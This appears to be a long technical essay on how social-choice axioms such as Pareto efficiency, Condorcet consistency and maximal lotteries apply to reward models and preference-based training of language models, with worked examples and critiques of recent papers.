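*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) notes that the published proof contains a wrong weight vector, but the theorem holds once the vector is corrected. The error seems to be in the first group's weights. The proof places c′ at (−ε, δε) with δ below 1, so annotators with weights (1, 1) would prefer c to c′. Weights of (1, 2/δ) give the ranking the proof needs.

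### A limited budget of reward gaps

Hollender and Kraiczy show the mechanism with a single annotator. Suppose her weights are (0.2, 1) and the responses are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). She values them at 0.2, 0 and 0.08, so she ranks a > c > b. The developer fits θ to her three preferences but requires it to have length 1. The best-fitting θ is about (1, 0.06), which ranks b above c.

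Her own weights, scaled to length 1, would get every comparison right, but their loss is higher:

| Comparison | Distance between responses | Loss with her weights | Loss with the best θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| a over c | 1.10 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| c over b | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Total | | 1.89 | 1.34 |

The loss falls when a reward gap widens in the correct direction, even if the order was already right. Because θ has a fixed length, the model can't make every gap as wide as possible. Pointing θ along the first feature greatly widens the gaps between a and the other two, while pointing it along the second would widen the gap between c and b only slightly, because those two are close together.

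A comparison gets more of the budget if it is more frequent or if its responses are further apart. If the comparison between c and b appeared eight times as often as each of the others, the best θ would rank all three responses correctly. Rescaling all three differences to length 1 would also give the correct ranking, but only barely.

Without the limit on θ, this example would not violate Pareto efficiency, because the developer could keep scaling up the annotator's own weights until the loss approached zero. When annotators disagree on a pair, the loss itself limits the reward gap. For a 60–40 split, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.41 and rises beyond that. If the disputed pairs cover every direction in the feature space, θ cannot grow without limit in any direction.

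### More flexible reward models

Using a more flexible model to fit the neglected pair does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can still violate both Pareto efficiency and PMC, even with only two features and three annotators.

In this construction, two annotators care only about the first feature and one cares only about the second. In every pair of responses but one, the response with more of the first feature has less of the second, so the annotators disagree. The responses are arranged so that the reward −x₁ − x₂ fits these disputed votes as well as any rewards could, and no other polynomial of the allowed degree fits them equally well. In the remaining pair, one response is slightly better on both features, so everyone prefers it, but the model scores it lower because the reward falls when either feature rises. If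 the features were helpfulness and honesty, and each principle acted as a voter, the model would penalise a response for being both more helpful and more honest.

They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. For any fixed width of at least two, training can violate Pareto efficiency under some finite limit on the size of the parameters.

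More flexible models need more responses in these constructions. A quadratic reward needs 8, a polynomial of degree 10 needs 112 and a network with 10 hidden units needs 1,683. In each theorem, the model is fixed first and the dataset is then chosen to make it fail. For any given list of distinct responses, a polynomial of high enough degree can assign whatever rewards fit best, and those rewards again rank the responses in Borda order. The results therefore show that every fixed size of these models fails on some dataset, but they don't show that a particular model fails on a particular dataset.

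### Why majority labels are not enough

With free rewards, replacing split labels with the majority label gives Copeland's rule, which satisfies both Pareto efficiency and PMC. With linear rewards, this replacement guarantees PMC but not Pareto efficiency. Ge and colleagues prove that training on majority labels returns the majority ranking whenever some θ can produce it. But any linear rule that uses only the majority results violates Pareto efficiency on some profile.

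The counterexample has five annotators, nine responses and four features. Eight responses have one feature at 1 or −1 and the rest at zero. The ninth has every feature at 1/5 and beats each of the others by majority. Its reward is (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ + θ₄)/5, which is less than the largest absolute weight, and one of the eight always has a reward equal to that weight. A linear reward must therefore rank one of the eight above the ninth. Whichever one that is, the five annotators could have rankings that produce the same majority results but all place the ninth response above it. A rule that uses only majority results would return the same reward for those rankings, and so would violate a unanimous preference.

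The linear version of Kemeny's rule, which picks the θ whose ranking contradicts the fewest preferences, can also violate Pareto efficiency, but it satisfies PMC when a linear reward can produce the majority ranking.

### The leximax Copeland rule

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both criteria, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It builds a ranking from the top:

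1. Calculate each response's Copeland score and list every unanimous preference.
2. Starting with the highest score, look for a response that some θ can rank first while respecting all the unanimous preferences.
3. Keep that response in first place and fill the second place in the same way, then the third, until the ranking is complete.

Each check is a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly, and ranking m responses takes at most about m² checks. If a majority of annotators rank the same response first, the rule also ranks it first. Moving the winner up in an annotator's ranking never makes it lose.

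These guarantees assume that a linear reward could reproduce each annotator's own ranking. In the one-feature example at the start of this section, no linear reward can reproduce A > B > C. Putting A first would require a positive θ, which ranks C above B. The rule therefore moves on to B and returns B > C > A. This ranking respects the unanimous preference but puts the favourite of three annotators last. If no θ respected all the unanimous preferences, the rule would return nothing.

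The rule also requires the winner of each pair and whether the vote was unanimous, so each pair needs several annotators. Even if the rule produces the same ranking for two groups separately, it may produce a different one when the developer combines them. The rule sets only the order of the rewards, but policy training also depends on the size of the gaps between them, so the developer would have to choose those some other way.

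### Spreading the comparisons evenly

A developer who wants to keep ordinary training can change the data instead. Hollender and Kraiczy describe each comparison by the difference between its two feature vectors, which has a direction and a length. They prove that if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, and at least two annotators have different directions, then a linear reward trained on them satisfies Pareto efficiency, even for responses that nobody compared.

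With such data, an annotator's loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to her weights, and a smaller angle means a lower loss. Suppose every annotator prefers to move in some direction u, but θ points partly against it. Reversing the part of θ that points against u keeps the length of θ the same and reduces its angle to every annotator's weights. Everyone's loss falls, so the original θ was not optimal.

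Pareto efficiency can fail even when directions are evenly covered if the lengths vary with direction, as Hollender and Kraiczy show in an example with two features. A developer can easily equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before calculating the loss. Evening out the directions is harder because an embedding may have hundreds of dimensions. The theorem also assumes infinitely many comparisons and doesn't establish how many would be enough in practice. The developer could give more weight to rare directions or collect new comparisons along them. Whether the spread is even also depends on the embedding, since stretching one feature changes the angles between differences.

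The fitted reward still violates PMC when the data is evenly spread. If 60% of annotators share one set of weights and 40% share another, PMC requires the reward to follow the first group exactly, but the fitted reward falls between the two groups' weights. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that PMC is desirable here, because the reward would jump from one group's weights to the other's once the first group's share fell below half.

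### Giving each response some slack

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that a linear reward can produce the right ranking. They add a separate correction s(y), called slack, to each response's reward:

r(y) = θ₁x₁(y) + … + θ_d x_d(y) + s(y).

The method collects all the majority preferences, including unanimous ones, and removes enough to break any cycles, but never removes a unanimous one. A linear program then minimizes the total slack needed for the preferred response to lead by at least a margin η in every remaining pair. It limits each weight in θ to between −1 and 1, since otherwise the weights could grow until any margin was easy to meet.

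The resulting reward satisfies Pareto efficiency, PMC and Condorcet consistency on every profile, regardless of the features. Computing it takes one linear program for the whole dataset, whereas the leximax Copeland rule may need about m² linear programs.

But slack is defined only for the responses in the dataset. A new response has none, so the developer can deploy only the linear part of the reward, which may violate many of the preferences that the full reward satisfies. In one of the paper's examples, four responses have a single feature with values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and minimizing slack gives a θ that orders four of the six pairs wrongly. Reversing the sign of θ would get only two wrong.

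A second program therefore adds a penalty to the total slack. For each pair on which the linear part alone misses the margin η, the penalty is λ times the shortfall. A larger λ puts more emphasis on the linear part and usually increases the slack.

The second program also doesn't guarantee that the linear part respects unanimous preferences. It selects pairs from the majority results and applies the same penalty rate to each, whether the vote was 3–2 or 5–0. The theorem on majority-only rules therefore applies, so on some profiles the linear part violates a unanimous preference whatever the value of λ. A developer who cares most about unanimity could instead require the linear part to respect every unanimous preference, when some θ makes this possible.

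### What the experiments found

Nasipuri and colleagues tested the linear parts on the Habermas Machine deliberation data, which Google DeepMind collected. In each of 2,710 small elections, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. The researchers sampled 500 questions, which gave 2,000 statements, and used a small text encoder to turn each question and statement into 768 features. These are the shares of preferences that each method broke:

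| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Least slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack plus penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The paper describes the drop from 17.51% to 1.39% as a 16.12% reduction. It is 16.12 percentage points, or 92% of the original violations.

The comparison favours the linear programs because they are fitted directly to the majority preferences that the test counts, while the Bradley-Terry model is fitted to vote shares. A Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels would have been a closer competitor. The paper also describes no test on held-out questions, so the low rates may partly reflect 768 weights fitted closely to these 2,000 statements.

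When the researchers compressed the features, the Bradley-Terry model broke fewer unanimous preferences than the penalised program:

| Features | Linear Bradley-Terry | Slack plus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.34% | 9.26% |
| 250 | 6.29% | 8.04% |
| 500 | 3.34% | 5.07% |
| 768 | 2.24% | 0.44% |

The penalised program still broke fewer preferences overall at every size. A likely reason for the difference is that Bradley-Terry training counts all five votes, so a 5–0 result affects θ much more than a 3–2 result. The program treats the two alike, and with fewer features it has to break more preferences of both kinds. A developer who mainly cares about unanimity therefore has little reason to prefer the program unless there are many features.

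Nasipuri and colleagues prove that some linear reward satisfies all the selected preferences if there are at most d + 1 responses and their feature vectors are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). With 768 features, that covers up to 769 responses, so the four statements for a single question never cause a conflict on their own. Conflicts arise because one θ has to fit the preferences for hundreds of questions.

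### From a correct reward to a correct policy

Suppose the reward model does rank B above C, with the rewards of 0.31 and −1.24 that the free Bradley-Terry fit gave for the five-annotator profile. Suppose also that the base model produces C 90% of the time and B 10%, and never produces A. The trained policy weights each response by its base probability times exp(β · reward). At β = 1,

- B: 0.10 × e^0.31 ≈ 0.136
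- C: 0.90 × e^−1.24 ≈ 0.260

C's share is 0.260 / (0.136 + 0.260), or about 66%. Training has more than tripled B's probability, but users still get C about two-thirds of the time, although every annotator prefers B.

A correct reward order guarantees only that training multiplies B's probability by a larger factor than C's. For B to become more likely than C, the reward gap also has to outweigh the base model's preference for C:

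β · (r(B) − r(C)) > log(π_base(C) / π_base(B)).

Here the reward gap is 1.55 and the right-hand side is log 9, or about 2.20, so β must exceed 1.42. Reducing C to 1% would require a β of about 4.4. A larger β magnifies every mistake in the reward, so it is safer to train the base model on better examples first. The developer could also draw several responses and return the one with the highest reward, but with B at 10%, this takes 44 draws for a 99% chance of getting B at least once.

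The margins in the linear programs have the same weakness. Nasipuri and colleagues set the margin η to 0.00001 in their main experiments. At β = 1, a reward gap of that size raises the preferred response's odds by only 0.001%.

By the same reasoning, a small mistake in the reward may do little harm. In the one-annotator example, b's reward is about 0.09 above c's. At β = 1, training favours b over c by about 10%, and at β = 10 by a factor of about 2.6. The wrong gap is also small in Ge and colleagues' counterexample for the Bradley-Terry loss and in Hollender and Kraiczy's counterexamples for polynomials and networks, because the two misordered responses have very similar features. Whether the mistake matters depends on whether the responses are also close in meaning, which similar features don't guarantee.

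### Reward models that learn their own features

The theorems assume fixed features, but developers often train the features together with the last layer, which is why Halpern and colleagues call the linear model a convenient special case. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their results extend to deeper networks on top of a frozen embedding and to transformers, the architecture behind large language models, provided the size is fixed and the parameters are bounded.

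Learned features could weaken the mechanism behind the counterexamples. If every annotator prefers B to C, training can move their feature vectors apart, so a small change in θ has a larger effect on their order. Large reward models also seem to have spare capacity. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted after a single pass through the shuffled comparisons, which suggests that it could have given many of its training responses nearly independent rewards. Its ranking of those responses might then be close to the Borda order and respect most unanimous preferences.

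That is less reassuring for new responses, whose rewards depend entirely on how the model generalises. Developers also stop training early or penalise large parameters to avoid overfitting, and both measures limit the reward gaps the model can learn. If the budget explanation also applies here, the unanimous preferences most at risk are those on rare topics or about small differences in wording. Giving such pairs extra weight in the loss would be an easy remedy to try, but neither Hollender and Kraiczy nor Nasipuri and colleagues tested it on a large reward model.

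## Using a lottery when no single ranking is defensible

A reward model puts all responses in one order, and for some profiles every order is hard to defend. In the cyclic profile without S, for example, any response that a rule puts first loses to another by two annotators to one. A rule that returns a lottery can instead give P, Q and R equal probability.

### Maximal lotteries

Suppose two players each name a response and the annotators vote between them. Each player scores the votes for her response minus the votes against it. In the cyclic profile, the player who picks the row gets these scores:

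| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Q | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| S | 1 | −1 | −3 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum, because one player's gain is the other's loss, and either player may choose at random. A maximal lottery is an optimal strategy in this game. If M(x, y) is the majority margin of x over y, a lottery p is maximal when

Σ p(x) · M(x, y) ≥ 0 for every response y,

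where the sum runs over all responses x. The lottery then never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in the 1960s and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. As Halpern and colleagues note, others later rediscovered it under different names, and John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that at least one such lottery always exists.

These conditions are linear in the probabilities, so a computer can find a maximal lottery by linear programming. The cyclic profile is small enough to solve by hand. Write p, q, r and s for the probabilities of P, Q, R and S. Each possible opponent gives one inequality:

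- against P: r + s − q ≥ 0
- against Q: p − r − s ≥ 0
- against R: q − p − 3s ≥ 0
- against S: q + 3r − p ≥ 0

Adding the first three inequalities gives −3s ≥ 0, so S gets zero probability. The three then reduce to r ≥ q, p ≥ r and q ≥ p, so P, Q and R get one third each. In the five-annotator profile, A beats both B and C. Any lottery that sometimes returns B or C therefore loses to A on average, so the maximal lottery always returns A.

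### What maximal lotteries guarantee

The same reasoning shows that a maximal lottery always returns the Condorcet winner if there is one. It is also ex post efficient, meaning it never returns a response that every annotator ranks below some other response. If every annotator prefers X to Y, then X beats Y and does at least as well as Y against every other response. If a maximal lottery gave Y any probability, moving that probability to X would produce a lottery that beats it, which is impossible because no lottery beats a maximal lottery.

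Clones cause fewer problems for the lottery than for the Borda count. If someone adds an exact copy of R, R and its copy split R's one-third probability in some proportion, and P and Q each keep one third. S, which all three annotators rank directly below R, has no effect on the lottery.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) proves that this resistance to clones conflicts with population-consistency, another attractive condition, unless the rule may use chance. Population-consistency requires that if two separate groups choose the same outcome, the combined group must choose it too. Maximal lotteries satisfy both conditions. Under a technical restriction on the probabilities, they are the only rule that satisfies both and a weak form of Condorcet consistency.

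*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* describes maximal lotteries as the only probabilistic rule that escapes Arrow's theorem. This claim relies on a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt, in which independence of irrelevant alternatives applies to comparisons between lotteries, so whether one lottery beats another depends only on the responses that the two can return. Independence still fails in the everyday sense, because adding a third response can change the relative probabilities of the other two. If P and Q are the only responses in the cyclic profile, P wins 2–1 and gets all the probability, but once R is added, P and Q are equally likely.

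### Where they behave badly

When three responses form a cycle, the lottery gives each a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. This violates monotonicity, because a response can gain support and become less likely to be chosen. Suppose two annotators rank P > Q > R, and three others rank Q > R > P, R > P > Q and R > Q > P respectively. P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each by 3–2, so each response has a probability of one third. If the last annotator moves P above Q, P beats Q by 4–1, and the probabilities become 20% for P, 20% for Q and 60% for R.

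The annotator can also manipulate the rule. If her sincere ranking is R > Q > P, falsely reporting that she prefers P to Q raises the chance of selecting her favourite, R, from 33% to 60% and lowers the chance of selecting her last choice, P, from 33% to 20%.

Small changes in who votes can also shift the lottery. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) applies the method to comparisons of AI models. In the English-language comparisons, one model is a Condorcet winner and gets all the probability, while the Spanish-language comparisons produce a mixture. Small changes in the groups' weights shift the lottery even when no majority reverses. To address this, the paper proposes choosing the lottery with the best worst-case result over a range of plausible weightings.

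Halpern and colleagues point out that adding an approximate clone of an answer can change the lottery, however close the clone is to the original. Suppose Z beats X by 50.5% to 49.5% and so gets all the probability. A paraphrase of X with a slightly friendlier opening might beat both X and Z by the same narrow margin. It would then get all the probability, and the model would switch from Z to the paraphrase even though annotators barely distinguish it from X.

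A maximal lottery also does not rank the responses to which it assigns zero probability. In the five-annotator profile, B and C both get zero, although all five annotators prefer B to C. If a content filter blocks A, the developer has to solve the game again without A.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A linear program needs a list of possible responses, which a language model does not provide. In 2023, Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method that avoids this requirement, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). The developer trains a preference model to predict, for a given prompt and two responses, the share of people who prefer one response to the other. Because the model does not have to assign each response a score, it can represent cyclic preferences.

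The developer then trains the policy by self-play. The policy and a current or earlier version of it answer the same prompt, and training raises the probability of responses that the preference model predicts will win. The target is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. For a single prompt with a finite list of responses, this equilibrium is a maximal lottery, because a response's expected share of the vote is one half plus half its margin (as a share of voters).

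Many datasets force annotators to choose between two responses even when they are indifferent. *Jackpot!* shows that this doesn't change the target if indifferent annotators pick either response with equal probability. Meeting this condition requires at least showing the two responses in random order, since people may favour whichever comes first.

The experiments in the paper started from three copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One copy became a reward model, another a policy trained on that reward, and the last a policy trained by self-play. The only prompt asked for a favourite colour. For each test, the researchers simulated 2,048 comparisons:

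| Simulated population | Reward-based policy | Self-play policy |
|---|---|---|
| The five-annotator profile | B almost always | A almost always |
| The same annotators, without C | A almost always | A almost always |
| Three colours in a cycle | One arbitrary colour | About a third each |

The results match the theory, but the test was about as easy as it could be. There were three possible answers, each a single word, and the comparisons covered every pair many times. The experiments therefore confirm that self-play can find the right lottery when preferences are simple and known, but not that it does so for essays or medical advice, where the preference model has to generalise to responses nobody has compared.

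### Do practical versions still choose the Condorcet winner?

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the NLHF equilibrium is a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, and otherwise mixes at least three responses. Their proof covers the limit in which the penalty for leaving the base model shrinks to zero. Developers keep that penalty, as they do in RLHF. If β measures how weak it is, the equilibrium satisfies

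π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(β · P(y ≻ π)),

where P(y ≻ π) is the share of annotators who prefer y to a response drawn from the policy itself. For the five-annotator profile and a uniform base model, solving this equation gives:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 37% | 27% |
| 10 | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| 50 | 98.7% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

At β = 1, B is still slightly ahead of A. The exponent is a Borda score against the policy's own responses, so, as in the Bradley-Terry fit, A overtakes B only when C's share falls below 20%. This happens at a β of about 2.3. NLHF alone does not guarantee the majority's choice, so a developer who wants it has to check the trained policy.

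The preference model also makes mistakes. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the game with distorted vote shares, again without a penalty. Even if the predicted majorities are the wrong size, the equilibrium still returns the Condorcet winner as long as the model gets the direction of every majority right and predicts an even split between a response and itself.

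When there is no Condorcet winner, Shi and colleagues ask for Smith consistency, which requires the policy to return only responses from the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat everything outside it. For this, the distortion must also treat the two responses in a comparison alike. If the model predicts that 70% prefer X to Y, it must predict 30% when the order of the two is swapped. Several preference models in use don't guarantee this, but a developer can correct them by running the model in both orders and averaging the results.

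Smith consistency is a weak protection, though. In the cyclic profile, the Smith set contains all four responses, because S beats P. Suppose a preference model gets every direction right but predicts these shares:

- 65% for P over Q, Q over R and Q over S
- 55% for R over P
- 70% for S over P
- 60% for R over S, when the true share is 100%

The equilibrium lottery then returns P 30% of the time, Q 40% and S 30%. It satisfies Smith consistency, yet 30% of the time it returns a response that all three annotators rank below R. Errors in the sizes of majorities are therefore harmless when there is a Condorcet winner, but they can make the lottery violate Pareto efficiency when there isn't.

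### Random dictatorship

In the five-annotator profile, NLHF gives A all the probability and so preserves no minority preferences, although Liu and colleagues present it as a way to preserve them. A maximal lottery randomises because majorities conflict, so an option backed only by a minority that consistently loses gets no probability.

Random dictatorship does give minorities a share of the probability. It picks one annotator at random and returns her favourite response, so it returns A 60% of the time and B 40% in the five-annotator profile, and P, Q and R a third of the time each in the cyclic one. Despite its name, it treats all annotators equally. It is also strategyproof, because an annotator's report matters only if she is picked, and then she gets the response she named. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that with three or more responses and no ties in anyone's ranking, no other kind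 of rule is both strategyproof and ex post efficient.

Random dictatorship ignores compromises. If five annotators have five different favourites and all rank the same response second, random dictatorship never returns that response. A maximal lottery always does, because the compromise beats each favourite 4–1. Random dictatorship also selects fringe favourites in proportion to their support, so if 1% of annotators rank an abusive response first, users will see it 1% of the time.

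The rule can't be computed from pairwise vote shares either, as Kim and colleagues point out. Suppose one annotator ranks A > B > C and another ranks C > B > A. Every pair splits evenly, and the favourites are A and C. If the rankings were B > A > C and C > A > B, every pair would still split evenly, but the favourites would be B and C. A developer who wants to use this rule therefore has to record each annotator's favourite.

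### Giving groups weight by size

Kim and colleagues look for the nearest substitute that needs only pairwise shares. Besides monotonicity and their weak version of Pareto efficiency, they propose two axioms:

- Population-proportional alignment: each response's probability must be at least α times the share of annotators who rank it first. The factor α may depend on the profile but must be above zero.
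- Population-bounded manipulability: there must be a limit, which rises with a group's size, on the probability its favourite can reach if its members misreport. A group can make its favourite certain only if it includes everyone.

The method computes u(y), the lowest share of the vote that response y gets against any rival. The policy then returns each response with probability proportional to its u(y). A response's share of first places can't exceed u(y), because anyone who ranks it first prefers it to all its rivals.

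In the five-annotator profile, the worst results are 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C. In the cyclic profile, they are a third each for P, Q and R, and zero for S. In both profiles, the method gives the same lottery as random dictatorship. The two methods differ when the votes don't determine which responses are the annotators' favourites. With A > B > C and C > B > A, every worst result is 50%, so each response gets a third, even though B is nobody's favourite.

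A group of annotators who misreport their rankings can raise their favourite's probability to at most (1 + w)/2, where w is the group's share of all annotators. This limit is loose, since it allows a group of 20% to raise its favourite's probability to 60%, but the bound for a particular profile is often tighter.

Near-duplicates are a more serious problem. Suppose A has a copy, and annotators split evenly between the two versions. Each version's worst result is then 50%, and B's is still 40%. Together, the two versions now get 71% of the probability, up from 60%, and four versions would get 83%. Random dictatorship would keep the total at 60%.

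No rule can be both proportional in this sense and Condorcet-consistent, because proportionality requires giving B some probability in the five-annotator profile, which Condorcet consistency forbids. Kim and colleagues compromise by multiplying each u(y) by exp(k · u(y)). At k = 0, this is the proportional method. As k grows, the policy concentrates on the response whose worst result is best, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. At k = 10, A gets 92% and B gets 8%.

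A test of the method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. It measured how often people preferred the policy's choice to a random film, and the lowest ratio of any film's probability of being chosen to its share of first-place rankings. RLHF and NLHF won about 78% and 77% of comparisons, but both had a ratio of zero because they never chose some films that people had ranked first. The proportional method won 60%, with a ratio of 0.49. Increasing k raised its win rate to RLHF's level but lowered its ratio to zero.

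The results for language models are weaker. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on simulated preferences about colours and compared the result with that of direct preference optimization. The lowest ratio rose from zero to only 0.09, so at least one colour appeared less than a tenth as often as its support warranted, and the win rate against the original model fell from 86% to 62%. On more realistic prompts, with GPT-4.1 as annotator, the ratio rose from 0.38 to 0.50 for preferences about style but only from 0.13 to 0.14 for preferences about expertise.

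### Several reward functions instead of one

Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira proposed another approach in 2025. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, the developer fits a small ensemble of reward functions whose combined choices match the observed vote shares, without first sorting annotators into groups. Two reward functions are enough for the five-annotator profile: one ranks A > B > C, with a weight of 60%, and the other ranks B > C > A, with a weight of 40%. Together they reproduce the shares of 60%, 60% and 100% exactly, which no single Bradley-Terry reward can do.

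The developer can train a separate policy on each reward function. If each policy returns its top response, drawing a policy at random for each prompt again returns A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Instead of drawing at random, she could show users both answers, merge them into a consensus statement, or let users say which policy suits them.

Like every method based on pairwise shares, the ensemble cannot distinguish between populations that produce the same shares. When all three pairs split evenly, an ensemble with equal weight on A > B > C and C > B > A fits perfectly, and so does one with equal weight on B > A > C and C > A > B. Knowing how the same annotator answered several pairs would distinguish these two ensembles.

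### When is it acceptable to randomise?

The case for a lottery is strongest for matters of taste. If someone asks for a poem and the model doesn't know what she likes, nobody is wronged when it draws from several styles that people enjoy, and she can ask for another poem if she dislikes the first. Halpern and colleagues add that over repeated use, sampling from a mixture preserves the variety of the population's preferences, which they consider especially valuable in creative work.

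Lotteries are dangerous for safety refusals because users can ask again. Suppose 5% of annotators want a model to explain how to make a weapon, so the policy complies with 5% of such requests and refuses the rest. Someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting the instructions. In practice the 5% decide the policy, so it has to either always refuse a request like this or always comply.

A lottery is also a poor fit for questions of fact. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of independent annotators who are usually right is more likely to be right than one annotator drawn at random. If the fact is uncertain, the response should say so, as in "probably, but the evidence is mixed", because a draw would give some users a confident mistake.

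Whether a lottery treats people equally is harder to settle. Two tenants who ask whether they can withhold rent should not get opposite advice because of a random number. A lottery does give both the same chance of each answer, and some schools allocate places this way because they can't admit everyone. A model doesn't face that scarcity, since it can give every tenant the same advice. Where people disagree about values, it can also describe both positions in one response. Annotators can then rank that response too, and it may well rank above both one-sided answers.

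### Should a 60% majority take everything?

Kim and colleagues object to giving all the probability to the majority's choice, partly because a small change in support can reverse the result. If support for A over B rises from 49% to 51%, A's probability jumps from zero to one, whereas under a proportional rule it rises by two percentage points.

However, a proportional lottery gives the average annotator her favourite response less often than majority rule does. Suppose A and B are the only responses, 60% of annotators prefer A, and each annotator cares only about how often the model returns her favourite. If the model always returns A, the average annotator gets her favourite 60% of the time. Under a 60–40 lottery, this falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, because each minority annotator gains 40 percentage points but a larger number of majority annotators lose 40 each.

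That loss seems worth accepting when the same people would otherwise lose on every prompt, the answers are matters of taste, and users come back often enough to receive their share. It is harder to accept when everyone must share one answer, such as the wording of a policy. A lottery would then still leave some group with nothing, so the choice is between the majority's favourite and a compromise such as B. If a response affects only the person who requested it, asking them which kind they want is better than either rule, because each person can then have their own favourite.

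## Deciding whether rankings carry enough information

Choosing between the majority's favourite and a compromise is hard partly because rankings don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer X to Y by 0.1 on some scale of benefit, and 40% prefer Y to X by 0.9. Average welfare is higher under Y by 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.30. If every gap were 0.5, average welfare would be higher under X by 0.10. The rankings are the same in both cases, so no rule based on rankings alone can pick the better response in both.

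The five-annotator profile is ambiguous in the same way. If the three annotators who rank A first value A at 1 and B at 0.9, and the other two value B at 1 and A at 0, B's total is 4.7 and A's is 3. If the three instead value B at 0.1 and the other two value it at 0.2, B's total falls to 0.7 and A's stays at 3. C can never have the highest total, because every annotator prefers B to C.

### Comparing intensities between people

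Arrow deliberately left intensities out of his framework. He thought that comparing utilities between people had no meaning, because the numbers only describe each person's own choices. Someone whose utilities were all ten times as large would still make the same choices. But if we multiply the majority's utilities by ten in the first example, their gap grows from 0.1 to 1, and X then leads by 0.24.

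Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring the strength of each person's preferences doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem if nobody can compare those strengths between people. But he also argued that rough comparisons can be enough. His example was Nero playing the fiddle while Rome burned. One can judge that the Romans lost more than Nero gained without knowing exactly how to weigh his pleasure against their suffering.

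In the first population, Y is better than X unless a unit of the majority's utility counts more than six times as much as a unit of the minority's. In the second, X is better unless a unit of the minority's utility counts more than 1.5 times as much as a unit of the majority's. A developer who is confident only that people's scales differ by less than a factor of three can choose Y in the first population, but can't choose between X and Y in the second.

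Another reason to ignore intensities would hold even if they could be measured perfectly. If annotators represent the public, giving each of them one vote means that nobody gains influence by caring more, or by claiming to. Missing intensities are a problem mainly for a developer who aims to make people better off.

### What inconsistent answers reveal

People choose less consistently when two responses are close, so their inconsistency carries some information about intensity. Suppose each annotator has her own utilities between 0 and 1, and picks X over Y with probability

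σ(η · (u(X) − u(Y))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model applied to one person. The sharpness η measures how closely her answers follow her utilities. At η = 5, she picks the response she likes better 73% of the time if the two responses' utilities differ by 0.2, and 99% of the time if they differ by 1. If she could answer the same question many times independently, we could estimate the difference from how often she picked each response.

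Some of this information remains when many people each answer once. At η = 5, X wins 38% of comparisons in the first population above and 58% in the second, so most answers favour the better response in both populations.

That doesn't always happen. Suppose 32% of annotators prefer X by 1 and 68% prefer Y by 0.2. X wins half of the comparisons, just as it would if everyone were indifferent, but average welfare is 0.18 higher under X. If only 30% preferred X, Y would win 51% of the comparisons and the Bradley-Terry fit would rank it first, although average welfare would still be 0.16 higher under X.

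Strong preferences count for too little because of the shape of the choice curve. A gap of 1 is five times as large as a gap of 0.2, but it moves the probability only about twice as far from 50%. Halpern and colleagues point out that this problem arises with any choice curve that isn't a straight line.

### How much welfare a rule can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible loss by a rule's distortion, which is the largest ratio, over all populations, of the best average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the rule's policy. A rule with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best possible average, while one with a distortion of 4 may achieve only a quarter of it.

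They assume unlimited data from people who have different utilities but the same η. If each annotator makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. Maximal lotteries, which no other lottery beats on average, reach this bound exactly.

The lower bound comes from populations like the one with the even split. Suppose there are 100 responses. Response X has utility 1 for 32% of annotators and 0 for the rest, while each of the other 99 has utility 0.2 for the 68% majority and 0 for the minority. At η = 5, every comparison splits about evenly, so the data don't distinguish X from the other responses, and no rule can do better than chance at finding it. A rule will almost always return a response with an average utility of 0.14 instead of 0.32, a ratio of about 2.4. As the majority's utility gap and the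 minority's share shrink together, the ratio approaches 2.53, the bound for η = 5.

The proof that maximal lotteries reach the bound is short. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(η(u − v)) − ½ ≤ (η/4) · u − (σ(η) − ½) · v.

This holds because the choice curve is steepest at a gap of zero, where its slope is η/4, and flattens as the gap grows. Let u be an annotator's utility for a response from the lottery and v her utility for a response from the best policy. No policy beats the lottery on average, so the left side averages at least zero. The right side must then also average at least zero, which gives

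(σ(η) − ½) · W(best policy) ≤ (η/4) · W(lottery),

where W is average utility. Rearranging gives the formula above.

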